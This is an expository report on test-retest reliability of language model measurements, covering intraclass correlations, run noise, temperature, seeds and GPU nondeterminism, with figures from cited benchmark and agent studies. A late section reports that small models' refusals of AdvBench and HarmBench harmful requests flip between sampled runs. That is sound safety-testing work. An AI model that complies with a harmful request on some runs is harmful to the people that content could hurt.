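# Test-retest reliability of language model behavioral measures, from whole benchmarks to single items

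## What test-retest reliability means for a language model

Test-retest reliability is the consistency of a measurement repeated on the same subject under the same conditions. Psychologists and examination boards have used the idea since the early twentieth century. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, a guide from the Educational Testing Service, treats it as one part of the wider consistency of scores across occasions, editions of a test and raters. Researchers now apply it to large language models, which they test for knowledge and reasoning, for something like personality, and for behavior such as refusing a request or flattering the user.

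Suppose a model gets 71 of 100 questions right on Monday and 68 right on Tuesday, with the same questions, wording and settings. Three points can separate neighbors on a published ranking, so it matters whether the drop is more than noise. It also matters how many answers changed, because a net loss of three can come from three changed answers or from thirty-three.

An item is a single question, task or scenario in such a test. A subscale is a group of items, such as the chemistry questions, that the tester scores together within a larger test. A domain score covers a broad set of items, often several subscales. A run is one complete pass of the model through a fixed set of items. Tuesday's run counts as a retest because it repeated an earlier run with the same model, items, wording and settings.

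A language model can answer the same item differently on different runs, and the variation this causes in its score is called run noise. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, as Ye, Jin and colleagues explain in *Large language model psychometrics* (2025), it computes a probability for every token it could produce next. The software then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or takes the most probable one. The temperature setting controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens, and a temperature of zero means always taking the most probable one. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so the same seed should give the same draws. A temperature of zero should in principle remove run noise entirely, but it often doesn't. Lin (2026) warns in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large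 language model research in psychology* that outputs can still differ from call to call for technical reasons related to how providers run their models.

### True scores and errors

As a count, 71 contains no error. The model got exactly 71 items right. Traub and Rowley (1991) make this point about human examinees, and the trouble starts, as they observe, when someone reads the count as a measure of an ability. Classical test theory handles this by splitting the observed score $X$ into a true score $T$ and an error $E$:

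$$X = T + E$$

The true score is the average score over infinitely many replications of the test, and the error is the difference between a particular score and that average. Errors average zero and are uncorrelated with true scores. The word "true" is too strong, because the true score depends on which conditions investigators choose to let vary between replications. Lee and Harris (2025) point out in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, the chapter on the subject in a standard handbook, that no definition of a replication is universally correct.

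In an invented example, a language model always gets 65 of 100 items right, always gets 25 wrong, and gets each of the other 10 right half the time. Its true score is 70. It gets six of the ten unsteady items right on Monday and three on Tuesday, so it scores 71 and then 68. Each unsteady item contributes a variance of 0.25, for a total of 2.5. The typical error is the square root of that, 1.58 points. About one pair of runs in four would differ by three points or more, so the gap between Monday and Tuesday is unremarkable.

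The reliability coefficient needs more than one model, because it compares the error with the real differences between the things measured. If true scores and errors are uncorrelated, their variances add, and the coefficient is the true part of the total:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Reliability ranges from 0, when the scores are all noise, to 1, when they contain no noise. If the noise is about equally large on both days, reliability also equals the expected correlation between Monday's and Tuesday's scores across many models, because the two sets of results share only the true scores.

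The standard error of measurement (SEM) converts the coefficient back into points. The share of variance due to error is $1-\rho$, so

$$\text{SEM} = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation (SD) of the observed scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, works through a benchmark with an SD of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The SEM is $5\sqrt{0.10}$, or 1.58 points, which happens to be the error in the invented case. A 95% interval around one model's score then reaches about 3.2 points either way. A difference between two scores carries the errors of both, so its standard deviation is larger, about 2.2 points.

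If the same test, with the same noise, is given to a group of models whose true scores are closer together, with an SD of only 1.5 points, the true variance falls from 22.5 to 2.25 while the error variance stays at 2.5. The coefficient drops from 0.90 to 0.47, even though each model is as steady as before. A report therefore needs both figures. The coefficient measures how well the test can tell these particular models apart, and the SEM indicates how far a single score might move next time. Lee and Harris describe the SEM as relatively insensitive to the group tested, but it is tied to the test's own scale, so the SEM of a 100-point test can't be compared directly with that of a five-point rating.

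A model's scores can have a high reliability coefficient even when they often change between runs. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models each graded 996 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 4. For the GPT model, the intraclass correlation for a single run (a reliability coefficient computed from repeated scores) was 0.935, but two runs gave an answer exactly the same score only 36% of the time and differed by 0.24 points on average. That is very good for sorting strong answers from weak ones, but a difference of that size could change the result for a student a tenth of a point above the pass mark.

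### The same items, reworded items and new items

People who say that a score "isn't stable" may mean that it changes on a retest, on a parallel form, or on new items. A retest gives the model the same items in the same words. A parallel form keeps the same content but changes the wording, the layout, or the labels on the answer options. A test on new items draws a fresh set of questions from the same pool as the first set. A score that is stable under one of these tests may be unstable under another.

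Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers far more than repeating it does. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes work by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas, in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that earlier researchers had found in GPT models. A retest with the same labels would not have revealed this, because a model can consistently give one answer under one labeling and the opposite answer under the other.

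*New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Across the 22 models tested, estimates of generalized accuracy had wider error margins because they included the chance involved in choosing the questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

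In the invented case, run noise alone gave an error of 1.58 points. If the 100 items are a random draw from a large pool with the same mix of steady and unsteady items, the error of a single run as an estimate of accuracy on the whole pool is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}$, or 4.6 points. Most of that error is item-sampling noise, and repeating the same 100 items won't reduce that part. The usual error bar (the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of their number) estimates the 4.6-point error. NIST finds it valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, so anyone who uses it to judge whether Monday and Tuesday differ will miss real changes.

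This report covers the retest, the narrowest of the three checks. A high retest figure doesn't support claims about other wordings or other questions, but the other two checks still depend on it. If a score changes by four points after a rewording, we can't attribute the change to the rewording unless we know how much the score changes when the wording stays the same.

### From the total down to the single item

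Retest error can differ sharply between the whole test, its subscales and its single items. If the invented test is divided into ten subscales of ten items, each with one unsteady item, the same runs of the same model give a typical error of 1.6 percentage points for the total and 5 for each subscale. For a single unsteady item the error is 50 points, the largest possible for an item scored right or wrong.

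In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 as a judge (a language model that scores another model's output) to compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts. Three runs with the same setup gave totals of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss) between any two runs. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 toward one model and 49 toward the other, so the changes nearly canceled in the total. Yorke concludes that such a judge can be reliable enough to rank two models but not to label individual prompts.

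Items with fixed correct answers tend to give more consistent results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) ran seven systems five times each on nine benchmarks, most of which consist of questions with known answers. Through the API, the interface by which software calls a model directly, two runs agreed on whether an item was correct 96.9% of the time, a flip rate of about 3%, compared with Yorke's 21%. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any single cause, but it is wide enough that a general claim such as "language models are reliable" is close to useless unless it specifies the kind of item and the level of the score.

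### What differs from testing people

A person who sits the same test twice remembers some of it. They may repeat an answer to be consistent, look something up in between, or get bored. Psychologists therefore leave a gap, often of weeks, and hope the memory fades before the trait changes. A language model called through an API has no access to earlier conversations unless the tester includes their text. Chat products need more care because they can store memories about a user. Wang and colleagues switched off history and personalization, gave each trial a fresh browser profile, and put every question in a new chat window. When nothing carries over between trials, the tester can run the retest immediately.

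Testers can also retest a language model a thousand times. They can rarely test a person often enough to measure that person's error directly, so in human testing they estimate the standard error of measurement (SEM) from a whole group's scores, using the reliability coefficient. With a language model, they can repeat the run and take the standard deviation of the scores, without data from other models. In a workflow for such testing, Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or continuing until the average score is known to a precision set in advance. However many runs there are, they all come from one model. Lin's later review includes, in its list of threats to validity, analyzing 1,000 outputs as though they came from 1,000 independent participants.

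A model, unlike a person, can also be replaced between sessions. If a provider updates the model behind an unchanged name, the repeat is no longer a retest. Wang and colleagues note that commercial providers do not generally reveal which version produced a given chat response. Where a provider offers a dated version, the tester can request it by its full name, as Yorke did for her main runs, all completed in one day. She used the undated name for an earlier pair of runs, in May and August. From her figures, about 19% of outcomes changed between those two, no more than between same-day runs of the dated version. Any unannounced update between May and August therefore had no visible effect, though one pair of runs is weak evidence.

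The last difference, the small number of subjects, makes reliability harder to estimate. The coefficient depends on having many varied subjects. A human reliability study can recruit hundreds of people, but Wang and colleagues had seven systems. With seven, an observed correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.99. The systems also don't always differ much in their scores. When Wang and colleagues compared how the seven ranked through the API and through the chat products, the rank correlation was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on one where every system scored between 92% and 96%. That comparison isn't a retest, but closely spaced scores would weaken a retest correlation in the same way.

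There are exceptions. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Many of these models are modified copies of a few originals, so there are fewer independent cases than models. Other researchers create a population from a single model by having it answer in the role of many different people. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered survey questions as each of 340 respondents, ten times per respondent. On one question, the coefficient was 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures measure how consistently each model distinguishes between the 340 respondents, not how consistently a test distinguishes between models.

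### Conventional levels, and why reliable does not mean correct

Lin's review gives 0.70 to 0.90 as common benchmarks for established human tests. Its example of a good instrument is the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire with retest reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks. These benchmarks are conventions, and a test at 0.68 is barely less reliable than one at 0.70. At 0.70, 30% of the variance is error and the standard error of measurement is 0.55 of a standard deviation, which falls only to 0.32 at a reliability of 0.90. How much error is acceptable depends on what decision the score will inform and how hard that decision would be to undo. The conventions also developed around large samples of people, and a coefficient from a few similar models can fall below them even when every model's scores are nearly stable.

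Low reliability limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. A measure with a reliability of 0.40 cannot be expected to correlate above $\sqrt{0.40}$, about 0.63, with another measure, even if the other measure is perfectly reliable.

High reliability does not guarantee validity, which is how well a score supports the meaning people give it. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model read written comments and predicted the accompanying ratings. Across three independent runs on 11,020 cases, the predictions correlated at 0.992 from run to run, and any two runs gave the identical rating 87% of the time. However, the predictions agreed with the ground truth 67% of the time. Lee and Harris state the general rule that bias can lower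 validity but does not affect reliability. In the invented test, the 25 items that the model always gets wrong are as reliable as the 65 it always gets right, and a model that failed all 100 on every run would have an SEM of zero.

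## Choosing what the score has to tell apart

A reliability coefficient measures how well scores separate the members of a set, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which set. Generalizability theory, the branch of test theory that sorts score variance by its sources, calls these members the objects of measurement. They are nearly always people in human testing, but in language model research they vary from paper to paper, while the coefficient usually keeps the same name.

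The objects are models in *Business Arena* (2026), where each model runs a simulated trading company for 30 days, and configurations of an agent in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). They are 996 student answers in the short-answer grading study described earlier, and 291 marking criteria in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026). Many other studies take one model at a time and use the benchmark's questions as objects. Their coefficients show whether a model tends to fail the same questions each time it is tested.

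The coefficient over questions doesn't measure how well a test tells models apart. Suppose two models get the same 70 of 100 questions right on every run. The coefficient is 1 for both, yet the test can't distinguish them. Now suppose one model gets each question right with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. No question is harder than any other, so both coefficients are 0. But the models will score around 90 and 60, with standard deviations of about 3 and 5 points across runs, so the weaker model will almost never outscore the stronger one.

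*SpatiaLab* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning for models that read images, confuses the two. It reports intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.98 to 0.99 for Qwen-2.5-VL-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and infers that the gaps between models reflect genuine differences in capability. Each ICC was computed within a single model, so it doesn't support that inference. The paper also cites the small spread of each model's total between runs, which does support it.

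Even "models" can be ambiguous, because it can mean the models themselves or each model with a particular prompt configuration. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied 42 systems made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions scored by a judge, a single judge with unlimited questions could reach a reliability of at most 0.60 when telling apart the 42 systems. The limit fell to 0.40 for telling apart the 14 models, because more than half of the variance between systems came from the prompt configurations.

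### The intraclass correlation, worked twice

The simplest ICC, the one-way form, compares the spread between objects with the spread within them. With models as the objects and $k$ runs of each:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

The within-model mean square, $MS_W$, is the average variance of a model's scores across runs, so it estimates run noise. The between-model mean square, $MS_B$, is $k$ times the variance of the models' average scores. Those averages contain some run noise, which makes them vary more than the true scores, and subtracting $MS_W$ in the numerator removes this extra variance.

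Three invented models score 60, 70 and 80 on one run and 62, 68 and 82 on the next. The models' averages over the two runs are 61, 69 and 81. The variance of these averages is 101.3, so $MS_B$ is 202.7. Each model's two scores differ by two points, so their variance is 2, and $MS_W$ is also 2.

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{202.7 - 2}{202.7 + 2} = 0.98$$

Three other models score 68, 71 and 70 the first time and 70, 69 and 72 the second. Each model's score again changes by two points, so $MS_W$ is still 2. The models' averages are 69, 70 and 71, with a variance of 1, so $MS_B$ is also 2.

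$$\text{ICC} = \frac{2 - 2}{2 + 2} = 0$$

This effect, called restriction of range, earlier lowered a coefficient from 0.90 to 0.47 without any change in the noise. The estimate can fall below zero when the averages lie closer together than noise alone would typically put them. With three models, the 95% interval around that estimate of 0 reaches up to 0.95.

*Business Arena* has enough runs to show the effect in real models. Fifteen models each played ten times, with final net worth as the score, and the ICC for a single run was 0.626. When the researchers randomly split the ten runs into two halves, both halves had the same top three models in 98.7% of splits. The benchmark can therefore reliably identify the leading group, but it can't rank the models within it. The ICC among the top three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5), calculated from the published averages and standard deviations,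 is −0.04. Their averages range from about \$164,000 to \$188,000, and a single run typically differs from its model's average by about \$51,000.

A ceiling on scores has the same effect. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), differences between ten models explained the largest share of the variance in all six subject domains. But eight of the ten scored so near the top, within five percentage points of each other, that statistical tests could not separate them. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a question every strong model answers correctly gives no information about which is stronger, so a high overall coefficient can hide a failure to distinguish the models people want to compare. The size of the effect depends on the items. When Anand narrowed the comparison to ten current frontier models, the models' share of the variance fell from 16.6% to 1.9% on one set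 of prompts, but only from 19.2% to 15.7% on Arena-Hard.

### The error in points

The error in points doesn't have this problem. In both invented groups it is $\sqrt{MS_W}$, or 1.41 points for one run. The difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.41 = 2$ points, so two models must score about 3.9 points apart for the gap to pass the usual 95% threshold. Anand reports this minimum detectable difference as the primary figure, for the practical reason that the error is estimated from tens of thousands of judgments, while the spread between systems is estimated from only 42 systems. In that data the uncertainty was about 7% either way for the detectable difference and more than 100% for the variance between systems.

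*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tests how well models operate particle physics software. Ten locally run models scored between 0.603 and 0.813, and the standard deviation of a model's score over five runs averaged 0.0126. Scores from two single runs would therefore have to differ by roughly 0.035, a sixth of the range across models, to count as different. The paper warns against finely ranking models separated by one or two passed tasks.

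The share of results that stay the same can rank two models in the opposite order from the ICC. In the data from *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, Pixtral had an ICC of 0.862 and gave identical marks on all five runs for 36.4% of the criteria. Qwen2.5-VL had a lower ICC, 0.790, but gave identical marks for 41.9%.

### Consistency and absolute agreement

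The one-way ICC treats runs as interchangeable. This is usually right for language models, because "run 2" is only a label. It is wrong if something shifts every model's scores between runs, such as the tester switching to a judge that gives higher scores.

Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80, then 65, 75 and 85. A consistency ICC ignores the shift they share and comes out at 1. An absolute-agreement ICC counts the shift as error and comes out at 0.89. The consistency form, which *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses for questionnaires given five times to nine models, looks like the one-way formula with one substitution:

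$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{MS_B - MS_E}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_E}$$

Here $MS_E$ is the variation left within models after subtracting each run's average. Researchers often write ICC(1,1) for the one-way form, ICC(2,1) for absolute agreement and ICC(3,1) for consistency. When the second number is $k$, the ICC applies to an average of $k$ runs.

Consistency is enough for ranking models that were all tested together. Comparing a score with a fixed pass mark, or with last month's result, requires absolute agreement. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus in the measurement literature on the right formula for a retest, which is a good reason to name the one used. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest computing the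 one-way, consistency and absolute-agreement coefficients together. If the three are nearly equal, there was no systematic shift and the one-way figure is sufficient. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, there was a shift, and they consider the one-way figure misleading. All three formulas use the same scores, so this check needs no new data.

### One run or the average of several

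Averaging $k$ runs divides the run noise variance by $k$ and leaves the differences between objects alone, so the ICC rises:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

In *Business Arena*, reliability rises from 0.626 for a single run to 0.893 for the average of five runs and 0.944 for the average of ten. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, the average of three GPT runs reached 0.977, a level DeepSeek reached with one run. Reporting the figure for an average is legitimate only if users will also receive an average, because it overstates the reliability of a single run.

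*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. The researchers gave three models (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) the recordings and transcripts of 15 call-center conversations, cut into 552 segments. Each model rated every segment four times, at a temperature of 0.3, on measures such as emotion, engagement and communication style. The segments are the objects, so the ICC shows whether a measure can distinguish one moment of a call from another. The researchers first dropped measures that gave at least 99% of segments the same value.

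Single-run ICCs ranged from about zero to 1, and some four-run averages reached an ICC of 0.999. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, 46 measures had an ICC of at least 0.9 on a single run, and 98 did after averaging four runs. Of the study's 213 measures, 31 reached 0.9 in all three models on a single run, and 89 did after averaging. A system that adapts to a caller in real time normally has only one run, so the single-run count of 31 is the relevant one.

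By the formula above, an average of four runs reaches 0.999 only if a single run is at about 0.996. For GPT-4o audio, the paper lists twelve personalization measures with single-run values from 0.78 to 0.96 and four-run values that are all 0.999. Both sets of values can't be right, since even 0.96 would rise only to 0.99. The paper also prints the one-way formula under the label ICC(3,1). A large gap in reliability between single runs and averages is believable, but the highest figures shouldn't be quoted as typical.

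### An ICC over questions as a test of agents

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case for reporting ICCs, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They tested agents, which are models that can search the web or use other tools over several steps, and some models without search. The questions were 165 from GAIA, at three levels of difficulty, and 50 drawn at random from the 824 in FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. Most systems answered every question 64 times. The model o4-mini judged each answer against the reference, and timeouts counted as wrong. The researchers calculated a separate ICC for each system, using the one-way, single-run form with questions as the objects of measurement.

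On GAIA, the values ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest, both with web search. For FRAMES, the abstract gives a range of 0.4955 to 0.7118, but the results table also lists 0.735 for GPT-4o with search. An o4-mini research agent, which they ran only eight times per question because it was expensive, had values of 0.621 on GAIA and 0.664 on FRAMES.

Mustahsan and colleagues found that the estimates drifted downward as runs were added, then settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier GAIA levels and about 32 on the hardest. GPT-4o's value on the hardest level fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. Much of that drift comes from the formula. As printed, it estimates the variance between questions as the plain variance of the question averages, without subtracting the run noise left in them, which is largest when there are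 few runs. With the subtraction, GPT-4o's values on the easiest level stay at 0.56 to 0.57 from two runs onward. On the hardest level they rise from 0.20 with two runs to 0.27 with four and 0.30 with 64. So fewer runs than the paper recommends may be enough. But more runs can't make up for a shortage of questions. The hardest level has only 26, and GPT-4o gets fewer than two of them right on average.

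Their main practical advice is that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. The published variances make this advice testable because they also imply how often only one of two runs would answer a question correctly.

| Questions | Agent (with search) | Accuracy | ICC over questions | Expected disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
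| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |

On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5 has twice the ICC of GPT-4o, but its answers change between runs about twice as often. GPT-4o fails nearly every question there, so its results hardly vary from question to question, which lowers its ICC. This is restriction of range again, across questions rather than models. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate. In their guide to interpretation, they say that a low ICC can mean either an inconsistent agent or questions too similar in difficulty, but they ignore the second possibility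 in their advice about accuracy gains.

On FRAMES, accuracy rises by 13.8 points while the ICC falls from 0.735 to 0.496. By the proposed rule, the gain would not be trustworthy. GPT-5 is somewhat less steady here, but run noise in the difference between the two 64-run averages is only about 0.7 points, so the gain is real on these 50 questions. It is less certain that the gain would hold on the rest of FRAMES, because the 95% intervals for the two agents overlap (69% to 86% and 52% to 75%). Comparing the agents question by question, with the paired tests that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend elsewhere in the same paper, would settle this.

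## Running the repeat: what to hold fixed and what changes anyway

The formulas so far take run noise as given. A tester also has to know where the noise comes from, because changing a setting removes some causes, but others persist even when every setting stays the same.

### Temperature and seeds

At each step a model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The software converts the logits $z$ into probabilities, using the temperature $T$:

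$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, so the most likely tokens gain probability. With only two tokens, the formula raises the odds between them to the power $1/T$. If the first token has a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1, its odds are 4 to 1. At 0.3, the odds become $4^{1/0.3}$, or about 102 to 1, and its probability rises to 99%. The table compares this clear preference with a near-tie of 51% to 49%. If the first token has probability $p$, two runs pick different tokens with probability $2p(1-p)$.

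| Temperature | Clear preference: likelier token | Two runs differ | Near-tie: likelier token | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% | 32% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 88% | 21% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 2% | 53% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit instead. Above 0, lowering the temperature removes most of the variation where one token is clearly the most likely, but barely affects near-ties. Small chances of picking a different token also add up over a long answer. With a hundred clear choices like this one at a temperature of 0.3, two runs would produce the same text only about 14% of the time.

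A seed fixes the random numbers used to sample tokens, but not the tokens' probabilities. Suppose the software picks the first token whenever the random number is below 0.80, and the seed produces 0.795, so the software picks the first token. If a rounding difference lowers that token's probability to 0.79 in the repeat run, the same seed selects the second token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that differences in the probabilities have to be fixed in the serving software. At a temperature of 0, the software doesn't sample at random, so the seed has no effect.

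At higher temperatures, reusing one seed across runs suppresses the variation the retest is supposed to measure. Each run needs its own seed, which the tester should record.

### Why temperature 0 can still give different text

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. The rounding inside a language model is much finer than in this example, but the sums also have many more terms.

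A common explanation is that the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changing order to this kind of scheduling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published a few months later, disputes that. In its test, multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave identical results. By its account, the calculation from prompt to next-token probabilities normally contains no step whose result depends on which core finishes first.

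The order depends on the batch instead. A server processes several users' requests together, and its GPU routines split their sums differently for small and large batches to keep every core busy. One user's request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is. If exactly the same requests arrived in the same batches, the server would produce the same numbers each time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same account. The disagreement doesn't undermine the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware.

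Most rounding differences have no effect, because the leading token is well ahead. Yuan and colleagues report a case where it wasn't. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so everything after it can change.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer. The answers diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". By the thousandth token there were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

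The researchers then replaced the GPU routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

Yuan and colleagues instead calculated with more digits. The usual 16-bit format, BF16, stores 7 bits for the fractional part of a number, while the 32-bit format, FP32, stores 23. Calculating in FP32 made nearly all answers repeatable but doubled memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Both remedies require control of the serving software, which API customers don't usually have.

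### How much the score changes at temperature 0

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of 0 on 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16, which is fewer than three problems, and zero in FP32. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16, although more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their text. Most of those differences either didn't change the final answer or canceled out in the overall accuracy.

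These figures are too high for a retest on one machine but may be about right for an attempt to reproduce someone else's result. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, separates the two cases. He gave Qwen3-8B the same 256 school mathematics problems repeatedly at a temperature of 0. With nothing changed, the model's text differed between runs on 0.86% of problems. When he switched between two software packages that implement the same attention calculation, it differed on 52% to 55%. The model scored 90.2% with one package and 92.6% with the other, a gap that Verma rightly declines to treat as a stable difference in quality.

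Verma's book also contains an accidental retest. Two of its experiments ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, at the same two token limits. The scores were 92.04% and 91.96% at one limit and 93.18% and 93.25% at the other. Each gap equals one problem, though more results may have changed and canceled out.

Agents vary more. An agent acts on the results of its earlier commands, so one changed token can change which file it works on, not only its wording. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports 60,000 attempts by three models at the software repairs in SWE-Bench-Verified. The standard deviation between single runs exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of 0. By the formula for the difference between two scores, two single runs would have to differ by more than 4 points to pass the usual 95% threshold.

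### A refusal test at four temperatures

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how sampling affects whether a model refuses a harmful request, a decision that safety testers often record only once. He gave four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five seeds at each temperature, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

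The most quoted figures concern one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as judge. They measure how often a single run agreed with the majority label of the five runs at that temperature. Larsen also had Claude 3.5 Haiku label all four models' responses and published a stability index, the average share of the five runs that gave the most common label. The index measures the same quantity, so both sets of results fit in one table.

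| Model | Judge | Temp. 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.5% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.6% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.2% | 95.6% | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 94.5% |

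All these percentages overstate the reliability of a single run, because the five-run verdict includes the run being tested. If a model refused or complied at random with equal probability, one run would still agree with the majority of its five runs 69% of the time, while two separate runs would agree 50% of the time.

The retest figure is the rate at which two runs disagree, and counting pairs of labels gives a rough estimate of it. When a request's five labels split four to one, a single run disagrees with the majority 20% of the time, and two runs disagree with each other 40% of the time. For a three-to-two split, the rates are 40% and 60%. Two runs therefore disagree with each other about one and a half to two times as often as a single run disagrees with the majority. By this estimate, two runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama judge disagree on 2% to 3% of requests at a temperature of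 0 and 15% to 19% at 1.0.

Larsen recommends one run per request at a temperature of 0 and three at 0.3. At 0.3, the majority of three runs matched the five-run verdict for 97.4% of requests. That comparison favors agreement even more, since the three runs are also among the five.

At a temperature of 0, text again changed more often than results did. Llama gave identical text with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for 17.6%. The label changed at least once for 5.1% of Llama's requests and 9.2% of Qwen's, and the judge caused some of those changes. The text differed far less across Verma's repeated runs, but he used different prompts and a different software version, so the comparison doesn't show why.

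Instability also varied by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. A single flip rate for the whole set would mislead someone who cares about either category.

### Token limits, parsing and containers

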